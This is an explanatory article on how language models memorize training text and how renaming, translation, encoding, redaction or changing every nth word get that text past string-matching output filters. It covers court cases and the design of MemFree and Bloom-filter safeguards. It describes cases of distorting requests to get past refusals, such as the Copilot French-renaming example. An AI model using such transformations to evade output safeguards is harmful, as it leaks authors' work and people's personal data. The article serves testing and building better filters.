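# How simple changes of wording get memorized text past AI output filters, and how to test and build better ones

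## Memorized text and the places where companies try to stop it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write from enormous collections of books, web pages and computer code. They sometimes reproduce a piece of that training data word for word. To keep such passages from reaching users, companies often use output filters, which are programs that check a model's answer before the user sees it. The simplest filters use string matching, which treats an answer as copied if it contains a long enough run of characters or words identical to known text. A passage written in capital letters, translated into French or missing some of its words may contain no such run, but a reader can still recognize it and often restore the original.

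### How a model comes to recite a passage

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For example, a model trained on fairy tales will probably rank "time" as the most likely token after "once upon a" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, *The Files are in the Computer*, 2024). The system adds "time" to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes probabilities for the next token. Some systems always take the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. Others draw at random from the more likely tokens, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

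The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights contain no text file of *Pride and Prejudice*, but training can set them so that, after the novel's opening words, the correct next word is the most probable at every step, which lets the model reproduce the text. Memorized content is training data that a model can reproduce exactly or almost exactly. Cooper and Grimmelmann add that it must be a substantial portion of a specific piece of training data, so a model that can only summarize the plot or imitate Austen's irony has learned from the book without memorizing it. They place memorization at one end of a continuum of learning that has no natural dividing line. Some memorization is welcome, since a model should be able to list the fifty US states.

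Repetition in the training data is the best-supported cause of memorization. Each extra copy of a passage trains the model again to follow the same opening with the same continuation. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) grouped passages from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public training set, by how many copies it contained, from 2 to about 900. The share of passages a model could complete rose with the logarithm of the number of copies. Models also completed some passages with only a few copies, though rarely. In a sample that deliberately over-represented duplicates, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages the model could complete by 19 percentage points.

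Often-repeated text might also be simpler, which would make that result harder to interpret. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by randomly assigning passages to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data of new models, some trained on 100 billion tokens and some on 500 billion. Memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the training data, so the same number of copies led to weaker memorization in the models trained on more tokens.

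Extraction means getting a model to output memorized text on purpose, while regurgitation means that a model outputs it, whether or not the user wanted it. The difference matters in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the trade publication PPC Land, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and reported 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation. The publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts to non-public models and developer-only configurations, and triggered partial regurgitation of fewer than 2.6% of the works in dispute. These results are compatible because OpenAI's expert examined ordinary use, while the publishers' experts were deliberately trying to extract text. Neither result covers text that a chatbot copies from a web page it looks up, because that text doesn't have to be in the model's weights.

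### The 50-token test

Researchers usually measure memorization by trying to extract training data. They take 100 tokens from a training passage, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Carlini and colleagues used the 50-token target with prompts of various lengths. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) describes a 50-token prompt and a 50-token target as the predominant choice. Fifty tokens came to about 25 words in Carlini's data, which mixes source code with prose. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives about 37 words as the general equivalent and treats that length as the minimum for a sound claim.

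The length requirement helps rule out coincidence. Any model that writes decent English could produce a five-word run such as Cooper's example, "two cups on the table". The prompt also must not supply the text, because a chatbot that repeats a sentence the user has just typed gives no evidence about its training data.

Even a 50-token match can be accidental. Carlini and colleagues ran their prompts through GPT-2 models, which had different training data, and these still completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) addresses the same weakness by deleting every exact copy of 1,000 memorized sequences before training. That experiment follows earlier work in which models completed some texts word for word even though their training data contained no exact copy.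 A memorization test should therefore include a control of this sort.

A model's failure to complete a passage is weaker evidence about memorization than success, because a longer prompt may work where a short one fails. The largest model in Carlini's main experiments completed 33% of the sample when given 50 tokens of prompt and 65% when given 450. Results from short prompts are also less stable. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), placing other text before a short opening noticeably changed the probability of the memorized continuation, but this effect faded as the opening grew longer.

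The yes-or-no result hides a further quantity, namely how often the passage would come out if a user kept trying. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, compute it by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 target tokens, each given everything before it:

p = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀

If every token has a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%. The researchers count a passage as extracted when p is at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand, which requires a typical token probability of about 87%. They slid this test along the text of 200 books for 14 models with public weights and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, was an exception for a few titles and had memorized *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel almost entirely.

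The standard test for memorization requires an exact match of 50 tokens, so output with one changed word doesn't count as memorized. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reran Carlini's experiment for *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, using a looser criterion that also accepted close copies, and in the worst case the count doubled. They warn that the looser criterion produces both false positives and false negatives, but the difference is large, and an output filter that checks only for exact matches would miss all the close copies.

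### Five places to intervene

A company can act at five points between collecting the text and showing an answer.

To limit memorization, a company can start with the training data, by removing duplicates or leaving works out. A survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), reports that models trained without exact and near duplicates generated about a tenth as much memorized text. These changes must be made before training, so they can't remove a passage that a finished model has already memorized.

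Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as reciting a book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial systems in 2025. Two continued the text when simply instructed to, and the other two refused until the researchers distorted the request. Most experiments recovered a tenth of a book or less, but a few recovered nearly all of one. Refusal training also does not remove memorized content from the model. Cooper describes work from 2024 in which further training of ChatGPT weakened its refusals and led it to output pieces of *New York Times* articles.

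A check on the user's prompt can reject a request before the model receives it. At that point there is no copied text to detect, only the request, and a request to translate a famous paragraph looks much like a homework question.

The system can also block individual tokens as the model generates text. Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree decoding, which checks before adding each token whether it would complete an n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, that occurs in the training data. If so, it removes that token from the candidates and the model continues with another. They set n to ten.

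The output filter comes last. It checks the finished answer and can withhold it. GitHub's Copilot, a code-completion assistant, let users block suggestions that matched public code. According to Ippolito and colleagues, an overlap of roughly 150 characters was needed to trigger this filter.

Only the measures applied to training data keep a passage out of the model's weights. The others have to recognize the passage or the request for it every time, whatever form it takes.

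### Recalling and transforming in one answer

Ippolito and colleagues tried Copilot's filter on a well-known piece of public code, a function from the video game *Quake* that quickly approximates an inverse square root. When they supplied the function's opening as its programmers wrote it, Copilot stopped short of completing it. When they changed the names in the opening to French ones, Copilot completed the function with French names to match, and the filter let it pass. The calculation was the same. The mechanism has four steps:

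1. The prompt asks for a change of form, or simply sets an example of one.
2. The model recalls the passage and applies the change as it writes, so the original wording need never appear in the answer.
3. The filter compares the transformed answer with the reference text, meaning the original passage, finds no identical run of the required length, and lets the answer through.
4. The reader reverses the change, by hand or with software.

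The second step requires a model that can follow an instruction about style while reciting. Copilot could already do this in 2022, and Ippolito and colleagues expected the problem to get harder as models improved. Memorized text can also get past a filter without the user intending it. When given ordinary, unaltered openings of much-copied files, Copilot sometimes changed a capital letter, made a small error or altered the spacing, and the rest of the memorized text passed its filter.

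Models can also recall memorized text when the prompt changes. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) reports that models output personal data memorized in English when the prompt was a faithful translation of the English passage into another language. Paraphrases worked less well, and those in another language reproduced only a third to a half as many of the leaks as those in English. So recall does not require the original string, but it seems to depend on staying close to the original phrasing.

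A surface transformation changes the form of a text but leaves its content recoverable. Most of the transformations that testers have tried fall into four kinds. The first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* can stand in for any passage that a filter is meant to stop.

| Kind | The sentence after the change | How a reader undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference text) | It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a single man in possession of a good fortune, must be in want of a wife. | |
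| Renaming and restyling: new names, spelling or layout | IT IS A TRUTH UNIVERSALLY ACKNOWLEDGED, THAT A SINGLE MAN IN POSSESSION OF A GOOD FORTUNE, MUST BE IN WANT OF A WIFE. | Reads it as it stands |
| Translation | C'est une vérité universellement reconnue qu'un homme célibataire en possession d'une belle fortune doit avoir besoin d'une épouse. | Translates it back, recovering the sense and many of the words |
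| Encoding: other symbols by a fixed rule | Ju jt b usvui vojwfstbmmz… (each letter moved one place along the alphabet) | Applies the rule backwards and gets the exact text |
| Redaction: some words blanked out | It is a ____ universally acknowledged, that a single ____ in ____ of a good ____, must be in ____ of a ____. | Fills the gaps from context, from memory or from another source |

The capitals defeat only a filter that distinguishes upper from lower case. Normalization, which converts both texts to a standard form before comparing them, removes that difference at once. It does nothing for the French version, which shares just two whole words with the English, "possession" and "fortune". In the redacted version 17 of the 23 words are still Austen's, yet the longest unbroken run is five words. (The full sentence has only 117 characters, too few to trigger a 150-character filter in any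 form, so the comparison matters for a page or a chapter.)

A user can also redact the prompt, by supplying a passage with gaps and asking the model to fill them. The 50-token test may miss a model's ability to do this because it only measures how a model continues a passage from its opening. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), models trained to fill gaps put less probability on complete 32-token continuations than ordinary models did, but spread it over more partial reconstructions of the same passage.

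### Who is affected

Authors and publishers worry about copies that readers could use in place of the book, which is a separate matter from what the law regards as a copy. *On Memorization* (Authors Alliance, 2026) counts roughly 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States by May 2026. Not all writers want companies to suppress memorization. Authors Alliance, an authors' organization, opposes it and argues that people can do more with models that retain more. Programmers have a more practical concern, because public code often carries licence conditions and someone who accepts a suggestion with unfamiliar variable names may not know that another person wrote it.

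Even a very short memorized passage can harm people whose personal data was in the training set. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) gave Pythia-6.9b, an openly available model, the text that came before 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in its training data. The model completed 13.6% of them exactly. An attacker doesn't always need to know the preceding text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) prompted another open model 5,000 times with only a blank email header, and on average its replies contained 374 distinct addresses from the Enron company emails in its training data.

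A phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens or 150 characters, so thresholds chosen for books and code do not fit it. Satvaty and colleagues imagine a model that is trained on the sentence "John Smith's phone number is 012345678" and later writes a short story about calling John Smith and typing in that number. Although the story and the training sentence share no run of words longer than the name, the story reveals the phone number.

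## Deciding what must not come out

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a page of a novel that is still in copyright, and the chatbot answers with an accurate French translation. The answer passes the 50-token test because it shares no run of 50 tokens with the original. It may well still infringe copyright, because authors control translations of their books. If the page gives a real person's home address, the translation also discloses it. A tester therefore has to choose a standard before running any test, based on whom the safeguard should protect.

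Five possible standards treat the same three changes quite differently:

| Standard | Renamed or restyled copy | Translated copy | Redacted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of 50 tokens | No leak if a change interrupts every 50 tokens | No leak | No leak if a gap interrupts every 50 tokens |
| Near-verbatim match | Leak if the changes are few | No leak | Leak if the gaps are few |
| Copyright | Usually infringes | Usually infringes, as an adaptation | Infringes if enough protected wording remains |
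| US rules on removed author information | Violation only if someone removed the information from an existing copy | Same | Same |
| Personal data | Leak if the person is still identifiable | Leak | Leak unless the gaps hide the person or the fact |

Encoding is a simpler case. US copyright law defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". An encoded page fits that definition if software can recover the original text exactly. An output that encodes a phone number also still discloses it.

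### Wording, ideas and adaptations

In the United States, a copyright owner who sues over an output must show that the defendant actually copied the work, and that the output is substantially similar to the parts that copyright protects. It isn't enough that the work was in the training data. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) cite a 2024 ruling in which a California court dismissed the claim that every output of a model trained on the plaintiffs' books infringes.

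Copyright law sets no fixed number of words for substantial similarity. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation* magazine for printing about 300 words from former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, partly because those words were the heart of the book. Making small changes to copied text is also a weak defense. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930 that protection cannot stop at the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". If *Pride and Prejudice* were still in copyright, an edition that only renamed Elizabeth Bennet would plainly infringe.

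Copyright does not protect ideas, so anyone may write about a clever woman who misjudges a rich man. It protects expression, which includes an author's particular words and, in fiction, the detailed arrangement of characters and events. A retelling that follows Austen scene by scene therefore moves from the idea toward the expression. Judge Learned Hand thought nobody could ever fix the boundary between them. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the consolidated lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, refused to dismiss a claim about ChatGPT's detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*. He thought a reader could find the summary substantially similar to the novel because it carried over the plot, characters and themes. News articles get less of this protection because nobody owns the facts in them. A meaning-based filter that treated summaries of novels and news reports alike would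 therefore wrongly block some news summaries or wrongly allow some novel summaries.

Translation is a clearer case. The US statute lists it first among derivative works, the adaptations that only the copyright owner may make or authorize. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the same right over translations. A translation also has its own copyright. Austen's English text of *Pride and Prejudice* is in the public domain, but a model that recites a recent French translation is copying the translator's work. A filter that holds only the English original would have no French text to compare with the output.

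Renamed code is harder to judge than renamed prose. Copyright doesn't cover methods of calculation, and US courts often exclude the parts of a program dictated by efficiency or outside requirements before comparing it with another. A short mathematical routine may have little protected expression left after that, so changing its variable names could leave a harmless copy. The same change throughout a long program would probably leave an infringing one. For redacted text, the judgment depends on how much expression remains. A chapter redacted as lightly as the Austen sentence shown earlier would still contain a great deal of her expression. If only every fifth word survived, the answer itself would contain very little of it, even if a determined reader could restore the rest.

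Even a substantially similar output may be lawful. US courts can excuse copying as fair use after weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. For example, a critic may be allowed to quote a paragraph that a rival publisher could not lawfully print. An output filter can check the paragraph and perhaps the request, but usually has no information about what the user will do with the text, so it can only identify outputs that raise the question of fair use, not settle it.

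### Missing author names and the identical-copy dispute

Published code and news articles often carry the author's name, a copyright notice and licence terms, which US law calls copyright management information. Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to intentionally remove or alter this information without permission if they know, or have reason to know, that doing so will help or hide an infringement.

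A group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI under this section, alleging that Copilot reproduced their code without the licence details. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim in 2024, ruling that the section applies only to identical copies, not substantially similar ones, and that the programmers had not plausibly alleged identical copies (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024). Under such a rule, changing a variable name might defeat a claim. STM, an association of academic publishers, joined the Authors Guild and others in arguing on appeal that the statute does not require copies to be identical. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) describes a growing split among other trial judges over how the section applies to language models.

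The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026, for a different reason. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for the panel that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from a copy of an existing work. The claim failed even though the complaint included examples of "essentially verbatim" output. CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting the defendants, adds in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed the information. In these states, then, an output's similarity to an existing work matters mainly as evidence of removal, and a missing name proves little by itself. The programmers' claims for breach of contract had survived Tigar's ruling, so omitting a licence notice can still cause legal trouble.

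The panel declined to consider whether the companies had stripped author information while preparing the training data, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, revived a suit in which two news outlets, Raw Story and AlterNet, make a similar claim against OpenAI. Raw Story (2026) reports that the court found it plausible that the publisher had standing, meaning an injury real enough to sue over, and sent the case back so that the publisher could amend its complaint. The court did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law. An output filter cannot address this kind of claim, because the alleged removal happened before the model wrote anything.

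### What courts have made of outputs and filters

The best-known rulings on AI and copyright concern training, but in two of them the lack of infringing output helped the company. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use. The authors did not allege that infringing text had reached any user, and Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users to prevent that. Alsup compared the software to Google's limits on how much of a book users could see in search results, and wrote that the case would have been different if the outputs had been infringing. Since nobody disputed that the filter worked, the court had no reason to ask whether it would catch a translated or redacted passage.

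Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, in large part because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He noted that even prompts designed to draw out training text got no more than 50 words from any of those books. This result covers only the books and prompts tested. Another Llama test, described earlier, showed that two famous novels were almost entirely memorized, so results can depend on which books are tested.

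In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, a brief in the OpenAI litigation that supports neither party, Sag (2026) explains the principle he sees behind both decisions: copying that never communicates the author's original expression to a new audience does not replace the original, and is fair use if it does not significantly harm the original's market. If he is right, a working safeguard supports the legal defence of training as well as protecting authors from copies, but one that stops only exact copies supports that defence less than a company might think.

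The Munich Regional Court reached a different result on outputs in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a suit by the German music rights society. It ruled on 11 November 2025 that ChatGPT's outputs had infringed the copyright in nine sets of song lyrics. It found that the lyrics' original elements remained recognizable in the chatbot's answers. A recognizability test covers many altered copies that string matching would miss. The court also held OpenAI responsible rather than the users, because simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics and the company had chosen the training data and built the model. The judgment was open to appeal when it was issued.

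In New York, the parties to the consolidated OpenAI cases asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on 6 November. The decision may leave much about outputs open, since the news publishers' motion covers only training, according to *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026). OpenAI opposes that motion partly by citing an expert who found very few verbatim passages in ordinary conversations. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes an outside brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation argues that training ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. This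 distinction matters for filters because one that holds only training data would not recognize text from a page published after that data was collected.

Altered copies have come up most directly in a California case that several music publishers brought against Anthropic over the lyrics to 499 songs. The publishers complain of exact lyrics, distorted versions and AI-written substitutes, according to PayAuthors' summary of their motion, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Judge Eumi Lee said that AI "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, Lee complained of getting no clear answers about which categories of output were at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Lee had not ruled by late October. A tester can avoid part of this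 confusion by reporting exact copies, altered copies and imitations separately, since a court might treat each differently.

### Whether provoked outputs should count

People who test safeguards provoke outputs on purpose, and AI companies argue that such outputs should not count against the companies. In the lyrics case, Anthropic argues that the person who writes the prompt is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that the night before Anthropic filed its brief, the publishers dropped their indirect liability claims, which could have made Anthropic liable for users' infringement. The case therefore depends more on who "made" the copy.

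OpenAI made a similar argument against the *New York Times* in February 2024, saying that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and prompts that broke the terms of use. Sag's brief defends a more general version of the argument, that courts should judge how far a use transforms the original by the outputs it produces under realistic conditions. This argument has some merit, because the publisher is unlikely to lose a customer when someone who already has the first half of an article keeps trying until the second half appears.

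The music publishers reply that Claude supplied lyrics on request, that Anthropic had trained it to answer such requests, and that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after the publishers sued. Anthropic says it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them. When the prompt is simple, the Munich court's reasoning also favours the rights holders, because it treats the operator as the source of the text.

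Rights holders also can't see what ordinary users receive. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that news organizations asked the New York court in 2026 to sanction OpenAI. They accused the company of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content. If outsiders can't search the logs, trying to extract text from the model is almost their only way to find out what it will reproduce.

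Each side is right about a different question. Ordinary conversations are the better evidence of how many readers receive copied text, and so of harm to a market. They are weak evidence of whether a filter can stop someone who wants the text, which is why testers use altered requests. A provoked output should count in a test of the safeguard, but the tester should also record how many attempts it took, how much of the passage the prompt supplied, and whether an ordinary user might plausibly have asked the same thing. A translation that appears on the first polite request is a much more serious failure than one that appears on the nine-thousandth attempt.

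### Whether the model itself is a copy

The weights might be a copy of a book even if no user ever extracts it. If so, a company that published the weights would be distributing the book, and an output filter would not solve the problem. US courts can also order infringing copies destroyed. According to Lemley and Cooper, US courts have not yet confronted the question, and two European courts have given opposite answers. In *GEMA* the Munich court found that the model contained the song lyrics. The High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy of photographs owned by the agency Getty Images.

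Lemley and Cooper start from the fact that the same model may produce a passage on one attempt and something else on the next. Courts have never had to decide whether an object that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it under copyright law, and Lemley and Cooper find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful. They expect courts applying current law to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a particular work only if extracting that work is straightforward. They think this result is unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Meta and Anthropic, but had no clients as of July 2026.

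Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "straightforward". An earlier study of books by Lemley, Cooper and other researchers counted a passage as extracted even if it took about a thousand attempts on average, which few people would call straightforward. If a model refuses to recite a chapter but readily gives it with the characters renamed, extraction is arguably still straightforward, because a reader can restore the original in seconds.

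Cooper and Grimmelmann take the broader view that a model that has memorized a substantial portion of a work contains a copy of it, however hard it is for users to get the text out. In the same way, a compressed file contains a novel even though nobody can read the novel by looking at the file's bytes. On this view, refusal training and output filters change who can reach the copy but don't remove it. The two positions agree about a book that any user can obtain by asking, and about a book that the model never memorized. They disagree about text that only a specialist can extract, with access to the weights or after a great many attempts. Anyone who adopts the broader view has to test the model without its filters, because even a perfect score for the finished product wouldn't show whether the model contains a copy.

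### What the EU code of practice requires

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the copyright chapter, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in ways that infringe copyright. They also agree to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service or, for open-source models, to warn users about them in the documentation. These commitments apply whether the company builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another business.

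The code does not prescribe a particular filter, threshold or test. Its standard is infringement, so the outputs a signatory must prevent depend on copyright law, which also covers translations and adaptations. A company that blocks only long identical passages could argue that doing more would be disproportionate, but not that the commitment excludes translated passages altogether.

### Personal data

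Privacy law protects the information itself, so copyright's dispute over ideas and expression does not arise. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If someone's phone number is 555-0142, then "five five five, oh one four two" is the same information, and so is a version in French, in reverse order or in code. California made this explicit in a 2024 law, under which personal information can exist in many formats, including paper, video and AI systems that can output it.

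Removing a name does not always help, because the regulation takes into account every means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. "The only dentist in the village" may identify someone as well as a name does. Redaction can protect people only if it removes enough. One missing digit leaves ten possible phone numbers, which a caller could try in a few minutes, while four missing digits leave 10,000. A tester should ask whether a reader could still connect the fact to the person, and even one short answer can be enough to fail the test.

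For personal data, how the output was obtained matters less than in the copyright cases. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, among other things, the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, intentionally or not, is insignificant. Regulators can therefore take deliberately provoked outputs into account, even when the data appears in a changed format.

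## How string-matching filters work and what they block by mistake

Companies use string matching in place of harder judgments about copyright and privacy because it is fast and because a match gives them specific words to point to. How well it works depends mostly on how long a match must be and what the system does after finding one.

### Checking the finished answer

Ippolito and colleagues call the simplest design retroactive censoring. When the filter rejects a finished answer, the system reruns the model, with a different random seed each time, until an answer passes.

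Retrying helps little when a model has strongly memorized a passage. If it recites the passage on 99% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 90% of the time. With greedy decoding, every attempt produces the same text.

The filter also needs a rule for answers that are only partly copied. If it searches the training data for the complete answer, it will pass one that recites a paragraph and then continues with new text, which Ippolito and colleagues describe as common. Searching for shorter runs of text within the answer catches such cases, but then a single quoted paragraph can cause the filter to block a long and otherwise original reply.

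Chatbots usually display text while the model is still generating it, which makes it hard to check the whole answer before the user sees it. A company can delay the display until the check is complete, or check the text in pieces and sometimes cut the answer off in the middle.

### Blocking one token at a time

MemFree decoding, which Ippolito and colleagues built to study filters like Copilot's, needs a set D of forbidden n-grams from the training data. Starting with the user's prompt, it repeats these steps:

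1. Run the model on the text so far to get a score for every token in its vocabulary.
2. Join each candidate token to the last n − 1 tokens of the text, which makes one n-gram per candidate, and look up that n-gram in D.
3. If the n-gram is in D, lower the candidate's score to minus infinity, so that its probability becomes zero.
4. Choose the next token from the remaining candidates in the usual way, either by taking the most probable or by drawing at random.
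5. Add the token to the text and return to step 1, until the answer is long enough.

If s(t) is the model's original score for token t, the adjusted score is:

s′(t) = −∞ if the last n − 1 tokens followed by t are in D; otherwise s′(t) = s(t)

Each candidate needs only one lookup, because every earlier n-gram in the answer already passed the same check as the model wrote it. The program doesn't have to look up the whole vocabulary either, since the researchers' code starts with the most probable candidate and works down the list until one passes the check against D. MemFree therefore never has to throw away an answer and start again.

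The filter is very good at the narrow job of preventing exact copies. GPT-Neo 6B, an openly available model trained on the Pile, completed more than 12,000 of the test passages word for word without the filter and only four with it. Those four had appeared fewer than ten times in the training data, and the researchers had left such rare text out of D. In most answers, the filter changed fewer than five of the 50 tokens.

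An outsider can't add MemFree to a commercial chatbot, because it requires the training data and the model's score for each token. A filter that checks finished answers needs only the answers and something to compare them with, so a business can buy one from another company.

### Fitting the training data into memory

Ippolito and colleagues stored the n-grams in a Bloom filter because searching hundreds of gigabytes of text before every token would be far too slow. A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, is a compact data structure made of a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, the program applies several hash functions, each of which converts the n-gram into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, it computes the same positions and checks their bits. If any bit is still 0, the n-gram is certainly not in the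 set. If all of them are 1, the n-gram is probably in the set, although other entries may have set those bits.

A Bloom filter thus never misses an n-gram that somebody has added, but it sometimes reports one that nobody added. The designer can choose the rate of these false alarms, f, and pay for a lower rate with more memory:

bits per entry = −ln f / (ln 2)²

number of hash functions = bits per entry × ln 2

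Ippolito and colleagues used a false alarm rate of 1%, for which the formula gives 9.6 bits per entry and 6.6 hash functions, which they rounded up to seven. Storing ten tokens in full would take 160 bits, at two bytes per token. Tripling the memory to 28.8 bits per entry and using 20 hash functions would make false alarms ten thousand times rarer, at one in a million.

The number of entries has a larger effect on size. A Bloom filter for every distinct 10-gram in the Pile would take up 40.5 gigabytes. Keeping only repeated 10-grams reduced it to 1.6 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. At 9.6 bits per entry, these sizes correspond to about 34 billion and 1.3 billion entries. Running 10,000 lookups takes about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

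Models seldom memorize rare text, but omitting it from the filter leaves some personal data unprotected. In their main experiments, the researchers included only 10-grams that occurred at least ten times, so a home address that appeared on three web pages would not be in the filter.

### Two changed words

The first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* has 23 words. With n = 10 words, it contains 14 runs that could trigger a filter: words 1 to 10, words 2 to 11, and so on up to words 14 to 23. Now change the tenth word, "man", to "gentleman", and the twentieth, "want", to "need":

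> It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a single **gentleman** in possession of a good fortune, must be in **need** of a wife.

All 14 runs included word 10 or word 20, so no complete match remains. The longest unchanged runs are nine words each. The filter lets the sentence through even though 21 of its 23 words are Austen's and its meaning is the same.

Changing every nth word always gets a text past a filter that blocks runs of n matching words. A text of L words needs L/n changes, rounded down, so a 300-word page needs 30 when n is 10. A 150-character threshold is easier to avoid. At roughly 5.2 characters per word, including spaces, 150 characters is about 29 words, so ten changes to the page would be enough.

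MemFree can produce the altered sentence without any help from the user. Suppose a model has memorized the original and begins to recite it. The filter blocks "man" as the tenth word, so the model may write "gentleman" instead and then return to Austen's wording. The same thing can happen at word 20, where the next forbidden run ends. In some tests, Ippolito and colleagues found close copies with about one altered token after each run of ten.

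### Choosing the length of a match

A smaller n forces someone to change more of the text, as the Austen sentence shows:

| n (words) | Matching runs in the original sentence | Changes that remove every match | Words left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 19 | 4 | 19 |
| 10 | 14 | 2 | 21 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 22 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

Short runs of words also turn up in text that nobody copied. If a filter blocks any match of n consecutive words, then with n = 5 it would block "a hiker in possession of a good map", because "in possession of a good" appears in the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*. With n = 25, it would let the novel's whole 23-word sentence through. No value of n avoids both problems, because some common phrases, such as the titles of many laws, are longer than some passages worth protecting, such as phone numbers.

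Ippolito and colleagues chose ten tokens by judgment and called the choice very conservative, meaning that it errs toward blocking too much. Ten tokens is usually less text than ten words. They note that the filter can block the phrase "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." and the single word "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious".

One study checked how many reference answers from standard language tasks contained a 10-gram in the Bloom filter, since the filter would stop a model from giving those answers word for word. Among summaries of bills in the US Congress, 89% contained at least one forbidden 10-gram, such as part of a reference to the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. Among answers to short factual questions, the share was about 1%, mainly because few of them were at least ten tokens long. Some that were long enough contained names that a model can't rephrase,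 such as "Academia de Bellas Artes de San Fernando".

The filter made more mistakes in languages other than English. GPT-Neo's vocabulary is based on English text, so it breaks foreign words into more pieces. In German news summaries, the three words "zum neuen Vorsitzenden" ("as the new chairman") were enough to make a ten-token match. In a set of Russian descriptions, 43% of all 10-grams were in the filter, compared with 1 to 5% for most of the English tasks. A company that sets a threshold in tokens and tests it only in English could block a lot of ordinary Russian.

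Some of these matches are false alarms. In the abstracts of scientific papers, 87% of the examples had a match, but only 1.4% of the individual 10-grams did. Since the Bloom filter gives a false alarm on about 1% of lookups, roughly 70% of the matching 10-grams were probably false alarms. In MemFree, a false alarm changes one word, which is usually harmless. The same error rate would be too high for a filter that rejects whole answers, because a 200-token answer needs 191 lookups and has an 85% chance of at least one false alarm. Such a filter needs a much lower error rate, or a second step that compares each suspected match with the actual text.

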